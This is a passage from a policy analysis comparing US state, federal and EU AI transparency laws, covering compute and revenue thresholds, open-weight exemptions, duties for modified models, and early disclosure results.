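The 2023 bill's limits were far lower, and its user limit was nearly redundant. A service with 30,000 monthly users would exceed the limit of 100,000 outputs if each user received four answers a month, so almost any active service would reach the output limit first. A model's host can count its outputs precisely, but nobody can count the outputs of copies downloaded to private computers. Output counts would also have become a less useful measure over time, since an AI agent may call a model hundreds of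 times to finish one task. The 2026 bill dropped the output limit and raised the user limit more than 300-fold, which exempts small services unless they meet another trigger.

### Revenue and spending

Revenue thresholds are mainly about who can afford to comply. S.B. 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act uses two tiers, each of which requires a developer to exceed a revenue figure and reach a spending figure over the previous 36 months:

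| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Companies already keep revenue records for audits or taxes, and counting affiliates' revenue stops them from splitting a business to stay under the threshold. AI spending is harder to check because the bill counts money "attributable to" developing, training, securing or evaluating AI. A cloud company that uses the same chips for its own models and its customers' work would have to decide how much of their cost to count.

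Because the definition joins its thresholds with "and", a developer could spend heavily and still fall outside it. A startup could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, give the weights away and earn almost nothing. It would be a frontier developer but not a "large" one, so the FRONTIER Act would not require it to publish a safety framework, and it would be free to release a model that nobody could recall. A threshold based on spending alone would cover this startup.

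### How S.B. 1047 narrowed

California's S.B. 1047 shows how much depends on whether a bill joins its tests with "or" or "and". According to *Legal Considerations*, the version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with enough computing that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024, judged by common benchmarks. The final version dropped this second route and added a cost floor:

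May 2024: over 10^26 operations or equivalent performance

Final: over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost

Offering a test as an alternative to a threshold can only increase the number of models covered, while requiring models to meet both can only reduce it. The performance test would have covered more models each year as training became more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance kept halving every 8.4 months, matching a 10^26-operation model from mid-2024 would take about 8 × 10^24 operations by the end of 2026, close to the totals for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

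The cost floor would have made no difference at first, because 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million, but it would have started to matter as computing got cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a hardware trend in which each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing every year. At that rate, if 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would cost about $91 million in 2027, and the bill would no longer cover it. The floor followed complaints that the bill would stifle innovation. It would have protected smaller developers, but it relied on the assumption that a cheaper model is a safer one.

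Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom's objection fits the final version of the bill better than the May version, which would have covered efficient general-purpose models. Neither version would have covered a small model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at everything else. A year after the veto, Newsom signed S.B. 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. S.B. 53 is a much lighter law, which helps explain why he signed it after vetoing the earlier bill, but his point about small models applies equally to both.

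### Certainty against accuracy

Numerical thresholds have a large advantage over a capability test because they let nearly every developer tell that it is not covered. A university group training a model with 10^22 operations can tell without a lawyer that S.B. 53 does not apply to it. Under the "easily modified" test, the same group might have to commission tests of the model's weapons capabilities to be sure.

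The drawback of a compute threshold is that it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, as *Legal Considerations* points out. A capability test removes the first proxy and doesn't go out of date when training becomes more efficient, but its result comes later and is less certain.

Which mistake is worse depends on what the law requires. Wrongly covering a harmless model could keep a useful product off the market under a licensing law, but would be only a small burden under a disclosure law. This supports H.R. 8094's use of "or". That approach would work better if the FTC told small developers which tests it would accept as proof that the criterion doesn't apply to them.

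### Who can change the numbers

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated as hardware and training methods improve. More models exceed a threshold as chips get cheaper, so Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because increasingly capable models can be trained with less compute than the threshold.

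H.R. 8094 would let the FTC raise or lower its user, download and compute figures. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, although such advances are mostly a reason to lower a compute threshold. S.B. 53's definitions don't give an agency the power to change the figures. The final version of S.B. 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute figures from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million floor.

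Even an agency with full power to change a threshold may be slow to do so. *Legal Considerations* reports that the ordinary federal procedure takes several months to several years. It gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept overtaking the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

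The FTC could lower the 10^26 threshold, but it might not be able to change what the threshold counts, even if the computing used to run models came to matter more than the computing used to train them. The European Union's AI Act is more flexible. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An American agency with the same power could have considered designating GLM-5.2 in July 2026 based on CAISI's tests, without first deciding how easily anyone could modify it.

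## Who must disclose when a model is modified or openly released

H.R. 8094, the FRONTIER Act and the European Union's AI Act all require disclosures from a large company that trains a model and sells access to it. Their requirements differ much more once other people have the model's weights.

Suppose an American company trains a model with one trillion weights on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^26 operations. In three years it has spent $2 billion on AI and earned $80 million. It publishes the weights but keeps its training data and code private. A cloud company then hosts the model unchanged, and a software firm fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens of hospital paperwork and sells the result. An anonymous user trains the model to stop refusing requests and uploads that copy to a model-sharing website. The table shows the transparency duties each would have, assuming the model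 is also available in Europe.

| Step | H.R. 8094 | FRONTIER Act (July text) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model | Nothing until it provides the model | A published safety framework | Notice to the European Commission |
| The developer publishes the weights | All the disclosures | A report before or at release | All the duties for the most capable models |
| A cloud company hosts the model | Possibly all the disclosures | Nothing | Nothing as a model provider |
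| A firm fine-tunes the model | Probably a link and a report of its changes | Probably nothing | Nothing, because the change is too small |
| An anonymous user re-releases it without refusals | The same as the firm, if anyone can find the user | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

Every "probably" and "possibly" marks a place where the text supports more than one reading.

### Whether publishing weights "provides use"

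H.R. 8094 defines a covered entity as someone who "provides use of or services from" a foundation model that meets a trigger. This wording fits a company that runs a chatbot better than one that releases a model's weights as a file. A developer that releases weights could argue that it only published them, and that whoever runs the model provides the use.

That argument would probably fail, because one of the bill's triggers is 10 million monthly downloads. Counting downloads would be pointless if letting people download a model did not count as providing its use.

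The bigger problem is that the phrase may cover too many people. The cloud company in the example plainly provides services from a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Read literally, the bill makes the company a covered entity that must describe how the training data was collected, which it has no way of knowing. A website that only stores the model file might also "provide use" of the model. The FTC could fix this by letting hosts link to the developer's disclosures, but the bill doesn't require it to.

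Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that develops a model and uploads it to another company's repository is the model's provider. Uploading a model for public download counts as placing it on the market, even if the download is free.

The FRONTIER Act puts its duties on whoever trained the model, so a cloud company that didn't train it has no duties under the Act. The Act's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying", so publishing weights clearly counts as deployment.

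### The exemption for fully open-source models

H.R. 8094 does not define "fully open-source", and other texts define open-source release differently. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* describes open-source models as those whose developers disclose the weights, the code that generated them and information about the training data. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by Ball (2025), requires the training data itself to be available for download. The EU's exemption requires a free licence, the weights, and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the training data.

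| What the developer publishes | Brookings | Ball | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | No | No | Yes |
| The same, plus code and a description of the data | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, plus the data itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(The table assumes a free licence. It shows only whether a release counts as open source, since the EU withholds its exemption from the most capable models.)

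The word "fully" suggests that H.R. 8094's sponsors wanted something stricter than the EU's definition. Under Ball's version, the exemption would help few commercial developers, because publishing a training set gives rivals a valuable asset and copyright owners a list of works to sue over. Under the EU's version, it would exempt many of the world's most popular open-weight models.

How "fully open-source" is defined matters because the exemption overrides the modification criterion. A broad definition would exempt many of the models that the criterion was written to cover, and even the smaller number exempted under a strict definition would be just as easy to modify.

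The exemption is defensible. A developer that has published its weights, code and data has already revealed more than a disclosure form would, so also requiring the form looks like needless paperwork. The exemption also rewards developers for being open about their data.

This defence works for only some of the bill's disclosure items. An outsider with the data and code can work out where the data came from and roughly how much computing the training took. Outsiders can't learn from the files what risks the developer foresaw, how it handles incidents, or how the model performed in the developer's safety tests. They can run their own tests, but a serious test of weapons capability is expensive, and few people who download a model will pay for one.

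The EU exempts developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation, but they must still publish a summary of their training content because an open licence "does not necessarily reveal" much about the data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable ones.

H.R. 8094 could use the same approach in reverse. A fully open-source model does reveal its data, so Congress could waive the data items and keep the ones on risks and testing, or it could end the exemption for any model that meets the modification criterion. Ending the exemption would remove the contradiction, but a university group that had published everything would have to find out whether its model was dangerous. Waiving only the data items seems better, as long as the FTC accepts cheap screening tests from small developers.

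The exemption also applies to the model rather than the company. A cloud company could offer a fully open-source model to 50 million people without having to disclose anything about it. But if a firm fine-tuned that model on private data, the result would no longer be fully open-source, and the firm could have to make disclosures even though the original developer did not.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer also loses the EU exemption if its licence bars commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. Showing advertisements to users can also count as charging for the model, if people can use it only on the developer's own website. The developer may still forbid uses that would significantly endanger public safety, if the restriction is proportionate. H.R. 8094 contains nothing on licences, so the FTC would have to decide whether a model is "fully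 open-source" if large companies must negotiate for permission to use it.

### What a modifier must report

H.R. 8094 has a separate rule for a covered model that is "derived from or built upon" another covered model. If the original model complies with the rules, the modifier must link to the original developer's disclosure page. The modifier must also follow the rules on "any significant change, retraining, or adaptation". The software firm would therefore link to the developer's page and describe its own training on hospital paperwork.

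This division of work is sensible because each company reports what it knows, and the firm doesn't have to guess at the contents of 33 trillion tokens it never saw. The rule also applies to products that use another company's model through an application programming interface, so the developer of a tax adviser built on a hosted chatbot might have to provide a link as well.

The bill doesn't define a "significant" change. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The firm might therefore describe its hospital data accurately without knowing about the change that matters most for safety. It would have to repeat the safety tests to find out, and the derived-model rule doesn't clearly require that.

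The condition attached to the link is a more serious flaw. If the original developer ignores the law, the modifier has nothing to link to, and the bill doesn't expressly require it to name the original model instead. The modifier's customers would then get the least information about models from the least open developers. A short amendment requiring every modifier to name its base model, whether or not the original developer complies, would solve this.

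The anonymous uploader has the same disclosure duties as the software firm, because the copy without refusals exhibits whatever dangerous skills the original had and H.R. 8094 applies to persons as well as companies. But somebody who uploads an "uncensored" model under a false name is unlikely to file a disclosure with the FTC, and the agency would have to identify the person before it could act.

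Under Ball's simpler rule, anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the fine-tuned version. His draft would still require very little of most modifiers, because its disclosure duties begin at 25 million monthly users for most products and at $1 billion in research spending for safety frameworks. In lawsuits over harm, courts would consider who had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. A developer that published its weights would usually lack that control over someone else's copy.

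### Releasing weights as a "substantial modification"

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a frontier model that is new or has undergone a "substantial modification". The report covers the model's intended use, any restrictions, and the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. Its three examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing a model weight, and adding a new feature. If the developer in the example had first offered its model only through a website and published the weights six months later, the release could require a second report even though the weights had not changed.

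Under H.R. 8094, a developer with a popular hosted model would have to disclose all eight kinds of information. If it then published the weights, code and data, the model would become fully open-source and the duties would end, just as anyone in the world became able to remove its safeguards. The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open models and requires a new report when the risk changes.

A change requires the second report only if it "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk, which leaves open who decides what is necessary. Each large developer must describe in its safety framework how it makes that decision, and a Commerce Department official would have 180 days after enactment to issue criteria. The official could remove most of the doubt by stating that a first release of weights always necessitates an assessment.

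Smaller frontier developers would publish less detailed reports, because the bill requires them to include only risk assessments conducted under a safety framework, and smaller developers don't need to have one. They could release a frontier model's weights with a report that gave its release date and languages but no risk assessment. Even a large developer could assess the model as released, without fine-tuning it as an attacker would, because the bill doesn't prescribe the method.

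The bill also excludes some harms from "catastrophic risk", including harm from information that people can already get in similar form, but only if they can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". This condition especially affects open releases, because a developer couldn't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's downloadable model gives them too. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could each look harmless beside the last, and the condition helps prevent that.

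The FRONTIER Act could also create unexpected work for open developers, because it lists "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights among the incidents that a developer must report within 72 hours. The drafters probably had hackers in mind. But if an open model's licence forbids removing its safeguards, every uncensored copy is arguably an unauthorised modification, and the developer might have to report each one it learned about. A developer could avoid this by allowing all modifications, so the clause could give developers a perverse incentive to drop a safety condition from their licences.

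Under the bill's emergency powers, an order suspending a dangerous model would also apply to versions that people had made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging it, unless the order stated otherwise. However, the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. The government could use it to stop the developer from distributing the model, but not to stop a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone from running it.

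### Whose computing counts

The 10^26 threshold is hard to apply when one company starts from another's model. Let C be the computing that went into the original model and M the computing that the modifier added. In the example, C is 2 × 10^26 and M is

6 × 10^12 weights × (5 × 10^7) tokens = 3 × 10^20 operations

The software firm is over the threshold before it begins if the law counts C + M, but below it by a factor of more than 300,000 if the law counts only M.

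H.R. 8094 supports both readings. It covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which describes the firm's model regardless of who trained it. But the bill then mentions computing "used by the entity" and modifications "the entity applies", which suggests that each company counts only the computing it used itself.

The FRONTIER Act is also unclear. It counts the original training run plus any changes that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", but doesn't specify who must have made that earlier model. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the count as "the original training run and any subsequent substantial modification", which favours adding everything together. On that reading, a student who fine-tuned the example model over a weekend and shared the result would become a frontier developer and face penalties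 of up to $1 million a day for failing to publish a report.

The sponsors almost certainly didn't intend that. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, told Ripon Advance that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. The bill also defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, and a court could read this to mean the developer's own computing power.

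Counting only each company's own computing would leave a different gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which continues the training with 3 × 10^25 more. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company used more than 10^26, so neither would be covered. Two firms could split a training run solely to avoid being covered.

| Rule | Test | Software firm | Second company in the divided run |
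|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | C + M > 10^26 | Covered | Covered |
| Count only one's own | M > 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered |
| S.B. 1047's fine-tuning clause | M ≥ 3 × 10^25 and cost over $10 million, starting from a covered model | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU guideline | M > C/3 | Not covered | Covered |

The EU's rule handles both cases best. It ignores the firm's small adjustment and covers the second company, which did more than a quarter of the total work. Congress could get a similar result by counting C + M only when M was a substantial share of the total.

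### California's clause and the European third

The fine-tuning clause in California's vetoed S.B. 1047, which *Legal Considerations* quotes in full, applied only to models fine-tuned from an already covered model. It would therefore miss the second company in the divided run.

The clause's $10 million condition, like the bill's $100 million floor for new models, would have had little effect at first. The required 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $30 million, so the condition would have mattered only after computing prices fell by two thirds.

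The clause also determined when the original developer stopped being responsible. S.B. 1047 required developers to guard against catastrophic misuse of their models and of derivatives fine-tuned below the threshold. Developers of open models objected that they would be responsible for modifications by strangers who had downloaded their weights, and that nobody could shut down copies on other people's computers. Legislators responded by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. The fine-tuning threshold partly addressed the first objection by releasing the developer from responsibility for very expensive modifications.

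The $10 million threshold gave the original developer no relief in the usual case, because removing a model's refusals costs far less than that. The developer would have remained responsible for a modification that open developers can't prevent. The bill's supporters could reply that a developer knows this will happen and should account for it before releasing the weights. That reply is persuasive if the developer could have tested for the danger, but weaker if someone later combines the model with data or tools that didn't exist at release.

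The objection is much weaker against a disclosure law. Such a law requires a developer to describe how easily people can remove its safeguards, but doesn't make the developer responsible for what they do afterwards. The developer can also write the description before publishing anything.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that this does not apply to the original developer. When that developer retrains its own model, the Commission considers it the same model throughout its life.

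The Commission chose a fraction because the same fine-tuning data takes more computing on a bigger model. If both companies train all N weights, the first on D tokens and the second on d, the condition becomes

6 × N × d > (1/3) × 6 × N × D, or d > D/3

The size of the model cancels out of the calculation. The software firm used 50 million tokens, but it would need to use 11 trillion to become a provider of the example model. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

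A modifier who doesn't know how much compute the original model took, and can't estimate it, must use a substitute limit. For a model with systemic risk, that limit is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The true limit for the example model would be 6.7 × 10^25, so if its developer kept the training compute secret and modifiers couldn't estimate it, their limit would be twenty times lower. Preventing this is one practical use for the compute item in H.R. 8094, even if the FTC required only a rough number.

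A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the new version.

The one-third figure works for dividing paperwork between companies, but it is a poor guide to danger. The anonymous uploader could remove the example model's refusals with far less than a millionth of the original training compute. The Commission could still find that this significantly changed the model's systemic risk, because the figure is only an indication. But the Commission gives large modifiers their own duties because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change the risk, which implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of small changes. The original developer's risk assessment would then have to cover the removal of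 safeguards, and that is probably the right place for it.

The guidelines, which were still on the European Commission's website in April 2026, explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. The Commission has reserved the right to change its approach as the technology develops. Its AI Office has also published answers to questions about modified models, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

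### The dispute over open release

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, studied open weights for a report requested in President Biden's executive order. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them at that time, or to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

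The industry wants to keep that policy. In July 2026, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a statement asking policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid premature restrictions. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories argued that open weights increase competition, lower costs and free customers from relying on one supplier. They also argued that many outside teams can find and fix flaws in an open model, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

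These are good reasons not to ban open weights, but they are weak arguments against disclosure. Outside researchers can examine a model more efficiently if they know how its developer trained and tested it, and customers can use the same information to choose between suppliers. The strongest competition-based argument against disclosure is its cost, since the same paperwork is a larger burden for a small laboratory than for Microsoft.

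Outside scrutiny also has a limit with open models that it doesn't have with hosted ones. The developer of an open model can fix a flaw in a new version, but nobody can make people replace the old version, and attackers who benefit from the flaw have good reason to keep it.

The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them. A later version of the statement, published by Microsoft (2026), also concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". This loss of control is a fair objection to some continuing duties. For example, H.R. 8094 asks for information on how a developer monitors incidents, but a developer that releases its weights openly can't see how others use its model. It is also a reason to ask more of developers before release, when they can still change their minds.

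The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* responds to the concern that open release is irreversible by questioning how much harm would follow. It argues that getting text from a model isn't the main obstacle to making biological or chemical weapons, because an attacker also needs practical skill, a laboratory, materials and equipment.

It is much less reassuring about hacking, where an attacker needs little besides a computer. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models. It cites an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.AI, could build complete cyber exploits by itself. The model performed about as well as Mythos Preview, which was considered too dangerous for general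 release five months earlier. According to the committees, anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

The report also describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use open-weight models, but not that the attack would have failed without one. The report is itself an argument against Chinese technology, which it compares to Huawei's network equipment. Still, the evidence on hacking is much stronger than anything the government had in 2024.

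Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models and so competes with open ones, has published a position opposing a blanket ban on open weights. It instead calls for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The same standard would be harder for open models to meet, because a fair test has to assume that users will remove the safeguards.

Foreign developers are the hardest case for a disclosure law. The FTC has little power over a company with no American office or assets. If American developers had to publish their test results and Chinese ones ignored the rule, the law would burden only the models that the US government wants businesses to adopt. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source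 AI race* (2026).

The EU requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in Europe, but exempts open-source developers whose models don't pose systemic risk. If a developer clearly forbids the use of its model in Europe and a company there builds a product on it anyway, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties, so there is always someone within the regulator's reach.

American law could do something similar through the companies that host or adapt foreign models, which have offices, customers and bank accounts in the United States. The committees found that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Their recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", which lists a product's components, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese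 open weight AI draws rebuke*).

H.R. 8094 comes close to providing such a list with its rule on derived models. But an American firm that builds on a Chinese model whose developer ignores the FTC would not have to provide a link, and if its product met none of the bill's triggers, it would have no duties under the bill. Requiring the firm to name the base model would add one line of text and give customers most of the information the committees want them to have.

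## What disclosure laws already in force have produced

California and the European Union already require developers to publish some of the information that H.R. 8094 covers. Their experience is the best available guide to what the bill would produce, but it is short. Two California laws have applied since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. New York's and Illinois's laws do not take effect until January 2027.

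| Law | Start | Main public document | What it requires about modified models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Only a general risk assessment |
| California A.B. 2013 | January 2026 | Summary of training data | A summary from anyone who substantially modifies a system |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety framework | Only a general risk assessment |
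| Illinois S.B. 315 | January 2027 | Safety framework | Only a general risk assessment |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Summary of training data | For the most capable models, safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks, if the developer follows the EU's code |

### What the laws require

Under S.B. 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it every year. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* lists the other main duties. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering the model's capabilities, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek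 penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Developers send California confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risks from the models they use internally, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), and the RAISE Act will require similar reports. S.B. 53 doesn't require an outsider to check the California reports. The paper argues that developers still have little incentive to mislead, partly because their published frameworks give regulators a written record to use if a safety claim turns out to be false.

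A.B. 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, whatever the model's size. Its definition of a developer includes someone who substantially modifies a system, for example by fine-tuning it. Enforcement will probably rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under that law, and private parties can also sue.

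The RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's S.B. 315 imposes similar duties and adds yearly independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

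In the EU, most of the required documentation goes to regulators or to companies that build on the model. The main public document is the training-data summary, for which developers fill in a six-page form from the Commission's AI Office. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, and can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code requires signatories to maintain a safety framework and send the AI Office every update to it.

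### Little about modified models

S.B. 53 covers misuse after modification only indirectly. According to the definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces, a catastrophic risk can arise from a developer's "deployment" of a model, and deploying includes making the model available for others to modify or copy. A developer that releases its weights should therefore consider what people could foreseeably do after removing the safeguards. But the developer chooses how to assess that risk and need not fine-tune the model as an attacker would.

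The incident reporting rules leave a wider gap. Developers must report unauthorised modification of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a developer releases a frontier model under a licence that allows any modification, and someone removes its refusals and uses its advice to poison ten people, the developer would have no duty to report the poisonings. That rule wouldn't apply because the licence authorised the modification, and the rule on harm from catastrophic risks wouldn't apply because it requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

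California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down dangerous models and the derivatives they controlled. CSIS found no such requirement in any of the newer state bills. Those bills share four obligations, none of which necessarily involves testing a modified model.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a test of whether a model could be easily modified to do dangerous tasks. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to safeguards that are robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and requires them to consider how they release the model. A signatory that publishes weights would struggle to meet this standard with trained refusals alone. Signatories report their compliance to the AI Office, so the public may never see the results.

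### What developers disclosed before the laws applied

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how much developers disclosed shortly before most of these duties took effect. For the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the size of the training data or the results of risk evaluations. Seven of the 13 wrote their own reports (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025), and the researchers compiled reports for the other six.

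| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

A change in method explains much of the jump in 2024. In 2023 the researchers used only public information, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include unpublished facts. On average, each company revealed something new on about 17 indicators. A standard list of questions can therefore produce disclosure without any law, at least for a while. AI21 Labs reported its training compute (6 × 10^23 operations) and energy use in 2024 but withheld both in 2025. The 2025 average is hard to compare with the 2024 average because it includes new indicators.

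In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Companies that sell mainly to businesses did much better than the rest, especially on indicators about how they built their models, where they averaged about five times as many points. Business customers can refuse to buy until a supplier answers their questions, which may explain the difference.

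Companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. H.R. 8094 would cover training data and compute. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects skill or answers that were already in the training data. The bill doesn't specifically mention this overlap.

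Developers that released their models' weights weren't consistently transparent in other ways. Among them, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. If the FTC used that definition for "fully open-source", H.R. 8094's exemption would cover none of the sixteen.

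The Index can't show whether developers have become more open about modification, because none of its 100 indicators covers tests of models with their safeguards removed.

### Training-data summaries in Europe

Since 2 August 2025, the EU has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in January 2026 that a search had found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search did find four summaries from smaller developers, and a similar-looking Microsoft document that didn't mention the AI Act.

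They scored all five on up to 242 points, giving more weight to the important points. In the table, "transparency" means the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" means readers can obtain and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
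| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

A high score means the developer filled in the form well, which may not require revealing much. Bria AI, for example, reported training only on licensed data, for which the form requires few details. Microsoft may not have intended its document to be the legal summary, so its low score is weak evidence that the company broke the law.

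The missing summaries are also hard to interpret. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market in August 2025, but several large developers had released newer models without one. Nobody could fine them yet, and Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required. This suggests that the duty produced little from the largest companies in its first five months, when it couldn't be enforced. It doesn't show what they will publish now that the Commission can impose fines.

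OpenAI's later conduct suggests that enforcement increases disclosure. The researchers found no OpenAI summary in January, but the company later published one for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, a month after the Commission gained its power to fine. The summary was much fuller than the model's system card. This is the clearest sign so far that a legal duty increased disclosure, but it comes from only one company, and OpenAI might have published the summary anyway once it understood the form.

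SpeakLeash described Bielik as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model and gave details of its own data, which included Polish legal material and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. The researchers found no summary from Mistral, so a reader could learn about the fine-tuning data but not the original model's data. H.R. 8094's derived-model rule would have the same problem whenever the original developer had published nothing to link to.

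The summaries took considerable effort to find. The AI Act requires developers to publish them alongside the model but doesn't specify where, so the researchers looked through search engines, model repositories, legal pages and technical reports. Companies also filled in the same form in different ways, which made the summaries harder to compare. The central FTC page in H.R. 8094 would solve the first problem. The bill's machine-readable format would solve the second only if the FTC also specified what counts as an answer.

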